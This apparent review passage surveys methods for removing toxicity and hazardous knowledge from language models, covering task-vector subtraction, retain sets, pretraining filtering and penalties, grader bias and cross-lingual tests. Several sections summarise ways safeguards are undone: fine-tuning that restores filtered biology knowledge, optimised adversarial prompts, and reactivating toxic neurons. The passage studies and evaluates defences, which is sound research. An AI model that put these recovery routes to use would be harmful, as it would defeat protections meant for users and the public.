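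1. Add the scaled rows to find the direction halfway between them, $v^\circ = \hat v^+ + \hat v^-$. Hu and colleagues take this as the direction of general ability.
2. Project the toxic row onto that direction to obtain its general part, $(v^- \cdot \hat v^\circ)\,\hat v^\circ$.
3. Subtract the general part from the toxic row. What remains is the harmful part, $\text{Ext}(v^-)$.
4. Subtract the harmful part from the expert, $v' = v^+ - \lambda\,\text{Ext}(v^-)$.

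If $v^+ = (4,-3)$ and $v^- = (4,3)$, the direction halfway between them is the horizontal axis, so the general part of the toxic row $v^-$ is $(4,0)$ and the harmful part is $(0,3)$. With $\lambda = 1$, Ext-Sub gives $(4,-6)$, which keeps the 4 that both adapters share, while plain subtraction removes it and gives $(0,-6)$.

The four steps reduce to a single formula. The projection in step 2 is always $\tfrac{1}{2}|v^-|(\hat v^+ + \hat v^-)$, so

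$$v' = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{|v^-|}{|v^+|}\right)v^+ \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,v^-$$

Ext-Sub therefore enlarges the expert and subtracts half of the anti-expert, with no further step to identify toxicity. In the example, it multiplies the expert by 1.5.

This also offers a simple explanation for the method's main advantage. Hu and colleagues found that plain subtraction produced repetitive text at strengths above 0.6, while Ext-Sub remained stable at much higher settings. If the two rows are equally long, Ext-Sub at $\lambda = 2$ doubles the expert and subtracts the anti-expert once. Relative to the expert, that is plain subtraction at strength 0.5, which is still below 0.6. Comparing Ext-Sub with an enlarged expert alone would show how much of the benefit comes from the enlargement.

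Hu and colleagues tested for toxicity with 200 instructions, half of them toxic. They used two expert adapters, trained on the instruction datasets Alpaca-GPT4 and WizardLM. The table gives the share of responses that Detoxify scored above 0.8.

| Version | Alpaca-GPT4 expert | WizardLM expert |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 12.5% | 14.5% |
| Plain subtraction, best strength | 10.0% | 16.0% |
| Ext-Sub, $\lambda = 1$ | 9.0% | 13.5% |
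| Ext-Sub, best strength | 6.0% | 10.5% |

Ext-Sub did better than plain subtraction with both experts, but the best versions for Alpaca-GPT4 differ by only eight responses. At the same $\lambda$, plain subtraction removed slightly more toxicity, as its formula would suggest, because it subtracts twice as much of the anti-expert.

Hu and colleagues tested knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following only after using the method to remove untruthfulness. Both kinds of subtraction left these abilities close to the expert's, with Ext-Sub slightly weaker in reasoning and better at following instructions. Untruthfulness is also an easier case than toxicity, because its anti-expert learned false answers to the same instructions that the expert had learned to answer properly. The toxic anti-expert learned from news comments, paired with instructions that ChatGPT wrote to fit them. The comments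 differ from the expert's data in subject and style as well as toxicity, and Ext-Sub treats all these differences as harmful.

In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) instead separate the parts by size. They assume that a trained model already has plenty of general knowledge, so fine-tuning should change it little in the directions that hold this knowledge and a lot in those that hold something new.

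To find these directions, they first fine-tune the model on harmless text in the same format as the toxic text. They then apply singular value decomposition, which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple components with perpendicular directions:

$$W = \sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Next they fine-tune the original model on toxic text and express the resulting change $\Delta W$ in those directions,

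$$S = U^{\top} \Delta W\, V$$

where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$. Large values in $S$ count as harmful and small ones as general. The method rebuilds a task vector from the large values alone and subtracts it from the model. Gao and colleagues report that Ethos removes unwanted behaviour better than earlier task-vector methods, while keeping the models' usefulness close to that of the originals.

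The assumption is plausible for grammar, which a language model has already learned thoroughly, but it may fail for toxicity. A model that already writes fluent abuse will also change little when trained on more of it, so Ethos could classify the abuse the model has learned best as general knowledge and keep it. An unfamiliar but harmless way of writing could also produce large values. The training on harmless text is meant to prevent this, but it changes only the directions along which Ethos measures $\Delta W$ and leaves $\Delta W$ the same.

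Perpendicular directions in a weight matrix also don't necessarily correspond to separate kinds of knowledge. Writing one insult probably uses many of these directions, and the same ones may help the model write a film review. Ethos and Ext-Sub use harmless data to identify what toxic data has in common with ordinary text, so they can separate toxicity from useful ability only as well as the harmless data represents that overlap.

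### Choosing the text to keep

Hazardous knowledge has no polite paraphrase, so developers depend on a retain set and have to decide which harmless text to put in it.

Adding the retain set to the earlier calculation for gradient ascent shows why the choice matters. Let $g_f$ be the average gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on the forget set, $g_r$ the gradient on the retain set, and $g_h$ the gradient on some other harmless text that the developer wants to protect. With gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, one step at learning rate $\eta$ changes the loss on the harmless text by about

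$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_h \approx \eta\,\langle g_f, g_h\rangle - \eta\lambda\,\langle g_r, g_h\rangle$$

The first term is the damage from forgetting, as before. The second is the protection that the retain set provides, which is large only if the set resembles the text that needs protection.

Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's knowledge of hazardous biology and keep its knowledge of ordinary biology. In an invented example with $\eta = \lambda = 1$, the gradients for hazardous and ordinary biology overlap by 0.6. A retain set of random Wikipedia articles mostly protects abilities that were in little danger. It overlaps with ordinary biology by only 0.1, which leaves a net damage of 0.5. A retain set of biology textbooks overlaps by 0.5, which reduces the damage to 0.1.

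The textbooks also slow down the forgetting. If they overlap with the hazardous text by 0.6, and the hazardous text's overlap with itself is 1, then each step raises the loss on the hazardous text by only 0.4. With the Wikipedia articles, which overlap by 0.1, each step would raise it by 0.9. A developer who uses the textbooks therefore has to train for longer or accept less complete removal. A retain set that is too similar to the forget set may also contain some of the knowledge the developer wants to remove.

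Klein and Nabi measured Mistral-7B's perplexity on different kinds of text before and after their training. The results show how the damage varies with how different the text is from the toxic text. The last column converts the change in perplexity into the average fall in log-probability per token.

| Text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7.20 | 7.27 | 0.01 |
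| Held-out sentences, none toxic | 3.03 | 3.59 | 0.17 |
| Held-out sentences, all toxic | 5.04 | 7.94 | 0.45 |

The model's performance on Wikipedia text barely changed, but its performance on harmless validation sentences declined more than a third as much as on toxic ones. Testing only on Wikipedia would therefore have missed nearly all of the damage to harmless text. This damage occurred even though the training included neutral paraphrases, which act as a closely matched retain set.

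Zhu and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the retain set in their cybersecurity experiment, and Llama 3 lost its knowledge of ordinary computer security. The formula predicts this loss when the retain set is too distant, but they did not repeat the training with harmless security text instead. Klein and Nabi also did not try replacing their neutral paraphrases with random text. Their experiments show that nearby harmless text is vulnerable and that training on toxic text alone is disastrous, but they do not measure how much better a close retain set protects useful ability than a random one.

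The experiment with fictitious authors showed that similarity of subject does not always predict the damage. A developer should therefore compare candidate retain texts by their effect on the model as well as by topic. One way is to measure how strongly their gradients overlap with those of the text to be protected.

For toxicity, the retain set of harmless text from the same forums should include blunt criticism, so that the model can still disagree with someone. The developer should keep part of this text out of training and use it to test for damage to the model's useful abilities. If the classifier mislabels veiled hate as harmless and it ends up in the retain set, training will preserve the model's ability to produce it.

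## Toxic and hazardous text in pretraining data

The methods described so far mostly work on models that have already learned the unwanted material. Developers can also intervene during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge from a very large body of text. They can leave harmful text in the data, penalise the model for learning to write it, rewrite it or filter it out. The best choice seems to depend on the harm. Filtering has worked well against hazardous knowledge, but a model may be easier to detoxify later if its pretraining data included some abusive text.

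### Keeping toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that adding toxic text to pretraining data can make a model easier to detoxify. Because training against toxicity usually leaves a model able to write abuse, they would rather have the model represent toxicity clearly, so that developers can suppress it without disturbing other abilities.

A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of a concept $i$ by its largest overlap with any other concept:

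$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of concept $i$. Suppose toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity then also pushes them 8 units away from informal speech. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect would be half as large.

To see what makes a concept entangled, the researchers trained a tiny network with four-dimensional activations on sequences from three artificial sources. The network had to represent 12 patterns, so at least one pair had to overlap by 0.43 or more. One source was rarer than the other two. Its patterns were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards the average of about 0.8 as the source became more common. By analogy, a corpus with very little abuse would leave toxicity entangled with more common concepts. The experiment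 shows only that the entanglement of rare patterns falls towards the average, so it gives no reason to keep adding toxic text beyond that point.

Li and colleagues then pretrained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on the filtered web corpus C4 and posts from the forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of 5%, training two models on each mixture. For every attention head, they trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic ToxiGen statements from the head's output. With 25% 4chan text, the classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of them reached high accuracy.

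Inference-time intervention uses those heads to steer a model as it generates text. It picks the 30 heads whose classifiers are most accurate and, at every token, shifts their outputs away from the toxic direction. *CausalDetox* steers in much the same way but chooses heads by their estimated effect on toxicity.

The table compares the model trained without 4chan text ("clean") with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is a Perspective score from 0 to 100. Loss is the average negative log-probability per token on ordinary web text, and a rise of 0.1 means about 10% higher perplexity.

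| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen toxicity, clean | 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts toxicity, clean | 10% 4chan | Loss, clean | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
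| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, but every treatment worked better on it than on the clean model. Medium and strong steering also did more damage to it, so a fairer comparison uses settings with a similar loss, such as strong steering of the clean model (2.88) and medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85). In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The greater damage also fits poorly with the idea that toxicity has become less entangled, which predicts smaller side effects.

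The DPO results are more convincing because toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts more than halved with almost no extra loss. Ordinary instruction fine-tuning benefited much less from the 4chan text, improving by only about two points on each test.

Steered models were least toxic when 4chan text made up 10% of their pretraining data. Toxicity rose again with larger shares, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. General ability hardly changed. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, the MMLU score was 31.2% without 4chan text, 32.1% with 10% and 31.4% with 25%. These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so losses that would matter in a more capable model could go undetected at this level.

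Li and colleagues also tested resistance to adversarial prompts optimised by an algorithm to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the prompts succeeded in 46% of 200 cases against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. That difference could be due to chance, and the heavily steered 4chan model was also worse at predicting language in general.

The 10% figure probably won't carry over to larger models. C4 has already been filtered, and the clean model was trained on only 20 billion tokens of it, so its training data contained unusually little abuse. A current model may train on 10 trillion tokens of web text. If only 0.5% of that text were toxic, it would contain 50 billion toxic tokens, more than 20 times as many as the 10% mixture. The model might then represent toxicity clearly without any added toxic text, unless the share of toxic text matters more than the amount.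 Larger models also have more dimensions, though they represent more concepts too. The broader idea, that a model is hard to steer away from something rare in its training data, is more likely to hold at scale. Li and colleagues say that developers must find the right share by experiment. This takes a lot of compute, since even their 12 small models may have taken up to 2,300 GPU hours.

### Penalising the model for learning toxic text

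Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, take the opposite approach. They leave toxic text in the corpus but train the model not to predict it. To find the text that matters, they use influence functions, which estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example $x$ counted slightly more:

$$I(x) = -\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{toxic text})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$$

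The last factor is the gradient of the ordinary training loss on $x$, which determines how training on $x$ changes the weights. The first factor measures how that change affects the probability of toxic text. The middle factor, the inverse of the matrix $H$, corrects for the curvature of the loss, since changing some weights affects the loss much more than changing others. A high score means that training on $x$ makes toxic text more likely. For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ would have $10^{18}$ entries, so the method uses an approximation.

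The standard version of this method failed. Coalson and colleagues trained the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text, removed the examples with the highest influence and trained it again. Removing up to 10% of the examples reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the examples reduced toxicity by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%.

One reason is that punctuation and words like "the" help a model predict any text, including abuse, so harmless documents can receive high scores. Another is that a single score for a document of thousands of tokens can hide one abusive sentence or condemn all the harmless ones around it. IF-Guide therefore scores each token $x_{ij}$ separately and subtracts the average gradient for non-toxic text, $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$, from the one for toxic text, $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$:

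$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_{ij};\theta)$$

Subtracting one average from the other cancels what toxic and non-toxic text have in common, much as a matched expert does for an anti-expert. The averages come from about 20,000 toxic and 64,000 non-toxic examples in RealToxicityPrompts, although 10,000 examples worked almost as well. Coalson and colleagues first tried text written by the target model, but it was too rarely toxic and too uniform.

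The software then considers the 1% of tokens with the highest scores. It starts with documents that contain many of them, because isolated high scores are often spurious, and also selects one neighbouring token on each side. It stops when it has selected 2% of the corpus. With $T_i$ for the selected tokens in document $i$, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log p_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log p_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j})$$

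This is ordinary training on most tokens and gradient ascent on the selected ones. The model still works at $\lambda = 1$, presumably because the large majority of tokens are ordinary, but at higher values of $\lambda$ training broke down and the model repeated itself endlessly. The selected tokens also remain as context for later words, so the model can still learn how people respond to abuse.

The table gives toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts. Filtering here means replacing every training example that Detoxify scored above 0.25 with clean text.

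| Model | Ordinary training | Filtering | DPO | IF-Guide | Perplexity, ordinary → IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.560 | 0.304 | 0.330 | 0.054 | 25.8 → 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.575 | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.085 | 20.8 → 21.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.591 | 0.357 | 0.433 | 0.065 | 18.7 → 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.478 | 0.085 | 17.8 → 23.0 |

IF-Guide clearly reduced toxicity the most, but Detoxify was used both to select the toxic examples and to score the results. The reduction for Pythia-1B was smaller, from 0.563 to 0.230, when measured with a second classifier, which was designed to detect veiled hate.

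The increase in perplexity also grew with model size, from 4% for the smallest model to 29% for Llama. After IF-Guide, both billion-parameter models predicted web text worse than an ordinary Pythia-410M. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to their small training set and expect less damage with more data, but they did not test this by training a model from scratch on more data.

Using the penalty after pretraining did much less harm. Fine-tuning existing models with it for up to 800 million tokens reduced toxicity probability by a factor of 3.9 to 10.8 and raised perplexity by at most 6.5%. These models included Pythia-12B, the largest tested.

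In tests on Pythia-410M, the token selection and the penalty both mattered. When the model skipped the selected tokens in training instead of being penalized for them, its toxicity probability was 0.263, compared to 0.085 with the penalty. When Detoxify selected whole passages for the penalty, toxicity probability was 0.211 and perplexity rose to 88, because the penalty also applied to harmless words.

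Scoring a billion tokens with Llama-3.2-1B took 145 hours on one H100 graphics processor. Technical shortcuts and using Pythia-160M to score text for larger models cut this to 7.5 hours. The tokens selected by different scoring models overlapped by only about 45%, but the results were similar. Coalson and colleagues still consider the method impractical for commercial models with hundreds of billions of parameters. If scoring time scales with corpus size, Pythia-160M would need 75,000 GPU hours to score 10 trillion tokens. A large company could afford that, but nobody has shown that such a small model would select the right tokens for one a thousand times its size.

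The IF-Guide paper says that its method prevents models from learning toxic concepts. In the intermediate layers of Pythia-1B trained with IF-Guide, the average probability of toxic words never exceeded 0.004, whereas a model trained with DPO still favoured them until the last few layers. But another test in the paper suggests that the IF-Guide model can still be made toxic. The researchers calculated the average difference between its final activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts. When they subtracted multiples of this difference during generation, toxicity probability rose to 1.0.

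### Rewriting toxic text

Rewriting aims to keep what a toxic text is about and remove only the abuse. *Detoxification for LLM* prompts a Qwen2.5 model to do this with soft contrastive decoding, the gentler form of contrastive decoding described earlier. At every token, the software converts the difference $\delta$ between the rewriting model's predictions and a small toxic model's into a strength between 0 and 1:

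$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

The method then penalises the tokens whose probability the toxic model raises most, so it needs no separate step to mark toxic passages. It penalises at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the vocabulary, which is 9% with $\delta = 0.1$ and 41% with $\delta = 1$.

The size of the penalty is harder to justify. It is $\alpha$ times the absolute value of the toxic model's raw score for the token, so adding the same number to all of that model's raw scores would change every penalty without changing the model's probabilities.

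The software generates 18 rewrites of each text at six temperatures and picks the one that best balances low toxicity with similarity to the original. *Detoxification for LLM* then fine-tunes models on 640 of the rewrites. The table shows toxicity probability on ToxiGen for the groups covered by the rewritten hate speech.

| Model | Untreated | Rewriting by instructions alone | With ordinary contrastive decoding | With soft contrastive decoding | Perplexity, untreated → soft |
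|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 7.5 → 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 16.7 → 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 10.7 → 25.0 |

For these three models, instructions alone achieved 79–95% of the reduction. The soft version did better than ordinary contrastive decoding on two models and slightly worse on LLaMA-2. The toxic model mattered more for GPT-2 XL, whose toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 with the full method. (The abstract gives a starting point of 0.42, but that is a rival method's score.)

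After training on the rewrites, GPT-2 XL wrote shorter continuations, averaging 16.4 tokens instead of 17.9, even though the rewrites were slightly longer than the originals (an average length of 35.6, up from 34.0). The share of continuations with one to ten tokens rose from 3.4% to 7.4%, and the share with no text rose from 1.1% to 1.7%. Empty continuations can't be toxic, but there were too few to explain much of the improvement. The writing also became less varied, as the measure of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.43 to 0.22.

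Some prejudice remains after the rewriting. In one published example, the narrator still describes feeling uneasy when a Black man enters the shop, but more politely. A model trained on such text could learn to express the same views without triggering a toxicity classifier.

*Detoxification for LLM* presents rewriting as a way to prepare pretraining data, but its models had all finished pretraining on the original web text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tests the idea in pretraining itself, on a small corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences are toxic or hateful. Rewriting these sentences with Llama 3.3 70B slightly improved the trained model's performance but reduced its bias only a little. Deleting them reduced bias much more but slightly harmed performance.

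Another model, trained with the same number of harmless sentences removed instead, lost as much performance but did not show the same drop in bias. This suggests that deleting toxic text reduces bias because of what the text contains, while performance falls because there is less text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* says that rewriting may have reduced bias less because the larger model introduced its own biases. The experiment does not show how often the models would write abuse, but it is a reason not to assume that rewritten text is neutral.

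### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data can keep a model from learning hazardous biology. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

Their filter has two stages:

1. Llama 3.3 70B extracts key terms from the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biosecurity set, and software searches the training text for them. Any document that contains at least two of the terms goes to the second stage.
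2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, decides which of these documents to remove.

The keyword search flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main training corpus. The classifier processed only those documents, so it used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the main experiments, however, O'Brien and colleagues used the classifier for only one of the two filtered models, and only on the last 50 billion tokens. For the first 500 billion, they removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which must have included many harmless documents about biology.

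O'Brien and colleagues also improved the WMDP biosecurity test. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so a score well above the 25% expected from guessing does not prove that a model has the knowledge. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, they had the model assess each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored close to chance on that harder test, and the researchers observed no loss of ability outside biology.

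The main advantage of filtering is that it is hard to reverse. The researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the WMDP biosecurity documents, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, a method based on representation rerouting. Even harmless training on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but gave the filtered models no hazardous knowledge.

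The filter's keywords came from the same documents that the researchers used for the attack, so the filter was closely matched to the test. A real attacker might have material that the keywords don't cover. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much, since anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands more. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle and think collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

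Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models could answer questions about a biology paper when the prompt included its abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness, for example by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

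O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing hazardous facts with false ones. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP documents with incorrect information, then mixed the rewritten documents into the last part of training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

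O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the frontier developers who had mentioned filtering their pretraining data gave precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from the pretraining text, followed by separate safety training. The model's developers plan to add filters for individual harms later.

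### Where keeping and filtering conflict

The results of Li and colleagues, who studied toxicity, are compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues, who studied facts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can learn only from a small number of documents. If the result of an experiment is missing from the training data, a model will have difficulty inferring it from general text. Toxicity doesn't require such facts, because a model that has learned the concept of contempt and the names of social groups can combine them into an insult that wasn't in its training data.

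Other experiments support this distinction. With Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter, their model still produced something toxic for 41% of toxic prompts. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) combines filtering with other methods, such as putting harmful web text in a new context and tagging it. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of its models and found that the filtered ones were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behavior. But nobody seems to have varied toxic text and hazardous knowledge separately in the same model, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

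The distinction is also not entirely sharp. Recognising a coded slur takes precise knowledge that may appear in only a few places in the pretraining data, so filtering out those passages could plausibly leave a model unable to use the slur. It would also make the model worse at moderating posts that contain the slur.

The two approaches conflict most directly when a developer publishes a model's weights. Training on the 4chan text raised Olmo's toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 49.5 before any steering, and anyone with the weights can leave out the steering meant to offset that increase. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the steering on, so it has more to gain from toxic training data.

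Keeping toxic text and removing hazardous text can conflict when both appear in the same document. An extremist forum may contain both abuse and instructions for building weapons, and removing whole documents would remove both. Filtering by passage would let a developer keep the abuse and remove the instructions, but it would need a classifier that can tell them apart.

Li and colleagues' argument could extend to hazardous knowledge, since a model that knows nothing about dangerous biology may not recognise a dangerous question. The circuit-breaking results weaken this objection to filtering, because the method stopped filtered models from answering biology questions even though they had learned little about the subject in pretraining. Developers can also screen questions with a separate classifier, so the model that answers them doesn't need the knowledge.

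## Testing whether the removal holds

A method can score well even when removal has failed. The classifier may fail to detect the remaining harm, or the test may contain only the kinds of wording used in training. The model may also have kept an ability that returns after compression or further training, or it may have become less useful.

### Graders that share the data's blind spots

Suppose a model produces 100 crude and 100 veiled insults, and a classifier detects 95% of the crude ones but only 40% of the veiled ones. A developer who uses this classifier to select toxic examples will collect few veiled insults, so training might leave 5 crude and 90 veiled ones. The same classifier would then show a 70% fall in toxicity, although the number of insults fell by only 52.5%.

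This problem can also arise when two tools were trained on the same labels. Atil and colleagues used the human-labelled dataset TRuST to find the directions that represent toxicity in their models, then graded the results with a classifier trained on TRuST. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* presents a method that edits a model's activations using a probe, a simple classifier that reads those activations. The probe was trained on 561,808 comments released by Jigsaw, and the grader, Detoxify, was also trained on Jigsaw's public data. At the strongest setting, the method cut the toxicity of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.496 to 0.045, compared with 0.241 for DPO. A version without the probe worked less well on all four models at the same settings. The shared labels may explain part of that gap, though the probe may simply be a better way to choose the edits.

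A simple precaution is to grade with a different classifier. *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024) does this and adds human rankings. Zhao and colleagues similarly had GPT-4o recheck their DivDetox results. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication of DExperts, relies on Perspective alone, but it lists this as a limitation and recommends using several classifiers and human raters.

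A grader's flags also become less reliable as a model produces less toxic text. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of toxic text and wrongly flags 2% of harmless text. If half of a model's output is toxic, about 98% of the flags are correct. If only 1% is toxic, the classifier flags 2.9% of the output, and about 69% of those flags are wrong. Further training against this classifier would mostly teach the model to avoid harmless text.

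High agreement with human raters does not rule this out. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) tested an edit to selected weights in Qwen2-7B and had two annotators check the answers. In English, the classifier counted 84 unsafe answers before the edit and 7 afterwards, while the annotators counted 88 and 3. The classifier and the annotators agreed on 96% of answers both times, which implies about 100 answers in each test. After the edit, a classifier that flagged nothing would have agreed with the annotators 97% of the time. The annotators judged at most three of the seven flagged answers to be unsafe.

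Developers learn more from human ratings if they choose the sample carefully. Liu and colleagues drew 120 non-toxic prompts at random and collected 240 comparisons between DExperts and each of four other models. Three people rated each comparison, but most of the text was harmless. Welbl and colleagues included more high-scoring text, which helps find false alarms. To find missed abuse, developers should also have people check low-scoring text, especially on subjects where veiled hate is common.

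### Harms and languages missing from the data

A developer can test coverage by leaving one kind of harm out of the training data and then measuring how often the trained model produces it. Comparing that model with a second one trained with the harm included shows how much the missing examples matter. The same approach works for target groups and styles, such as testing on threats in a chat when the training data contains only forum comments.

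In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) tested unfamiliar phrasing by using adversarial prompts to try to recover facts that models had unlearned. The prompts succeeded in 11.6% of cases against the paper's own method, and in 16.5% and 19.8% against two strong competing methods. Repeating only the original questions would not have revealed these failures.

Testing a detoxified model in other languages is particularly demanding. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 English preference pairs, then tested them in 17 languages on about 1,000 prompts, some translated from English and others written to reflect a particular culture. The average toxicity probability fell from 46.8% to 3.9% for the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT, from 64.2% to 20.1% for Llama-3-8B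 and from 56.8% to 23.2% for Aya-23-8B. The larger models probably improved less because Li and colleagues trained less than 2% of their parameters.

They traced the transfer to neurons that respond to toxic prompts and promote toxic words in several languages. Training on English pairs makes these neurons less active, so the effect carries over to other languages. The effect was weakest in Hindi, Korean and Czech, perhaps because mGPT represents these languages less like English. An average over 17 languages can hide these weaker results. The test also covered only languages supported by Perspective, so it did not measure the effect in languages with no established classifier.

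In *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) report less consistent results. They fine-tuned Aya Expanse 8B on 300 neutral sentences in one language and had it complete toxic sentences in seven languages. Average toxicity before training was 23.1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training language | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|
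| Spanish | −10.4 |
| German | −9.3 |
| Arabic | −2.3 |
| Russian | −0.5 |
| English | +2.0 |
| Chinese | +8.2 |
| Hindi | +9.6 |

Toxicity rose in 22 of the 49 combinations of training and test language that Beniwal and colleagues tested, and the average fall across all 49 was only 0.4 points, although they describe cross-lingual detoxification as effective. Training on Hindi raised toxicity by 12.7 points even when the test was also in Hindi, so the method itself often failed, whatever the test language.

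Li and colleagues trained on toxic and acceptable text, while Beniwal and colleagues used only neutral text. This could explain why only Li and colleagues' method worked reliably, but they also used about 80 times as many examples, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the type of text was the reason.

Translated prompts can miss local forms of abuse. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system that rewrites toxic sentences and reports a manual check of 150 rewrites in each of 15 languages. The system often missed regional swear words in Spanish and Mandarin. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls cross-lingual safety unreliable and recommends tests based on each culture rather than on translated English prompts.

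Factual unlearning seems to transfer between languages less well than detoxification did in Li and colleagues' experiment. In *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning mostly affected the language it was applied in and transferred partially between similar languages such as English and French. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that forgetting often spreads between closely related languages but can be much weaker between languages with different scripts. Unlearning in language A may also affect language B more than unlearning in B affects A.

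Cross-lingual tests need a separate starting score for each language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B on facts in English, then tested it on them in several languages. Before unlearning, the model scored 97 in English, 86 in German and only 12 in Chinese, so a low Chinese score afterward would be weak evidence that the forgetting had spread. The studies cover private facts and bias, so hazardous knowledge needs its own cross-lingual tests.

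### Suppression without removal

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* shows how a model can become less toxic while keeping the components that produce toxic text. Lee and colleagues studied the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Medium, in which each neuron has two vectors. The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the neuron responds to the current activations $x$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the neuron adds to them:

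$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_i a(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $a$ is the layer's activation function. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that promote insults and swear words. DPO left these vectors almost unchanged but shifted the activations so that the corresponding neurons responded less. For example, a neuron with the key vector $(1,0)$ responds to the activations $(3,1)$ with a strength of 3 before the activation function. If earlier layers shift the activations to $(0,1)$, the strength is 0, although the neuron has not changed.

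DPO reduced GPT-2's average toxicity from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke very toxic text. When the researchers reactivated just seven of the toxic vectors, toxicity rose to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. The same intervention would probably have made the original GPT-2 more toxic, so the close match with the starting score may be partly a coincidence. Still, the model kept components that could produce toxic text.

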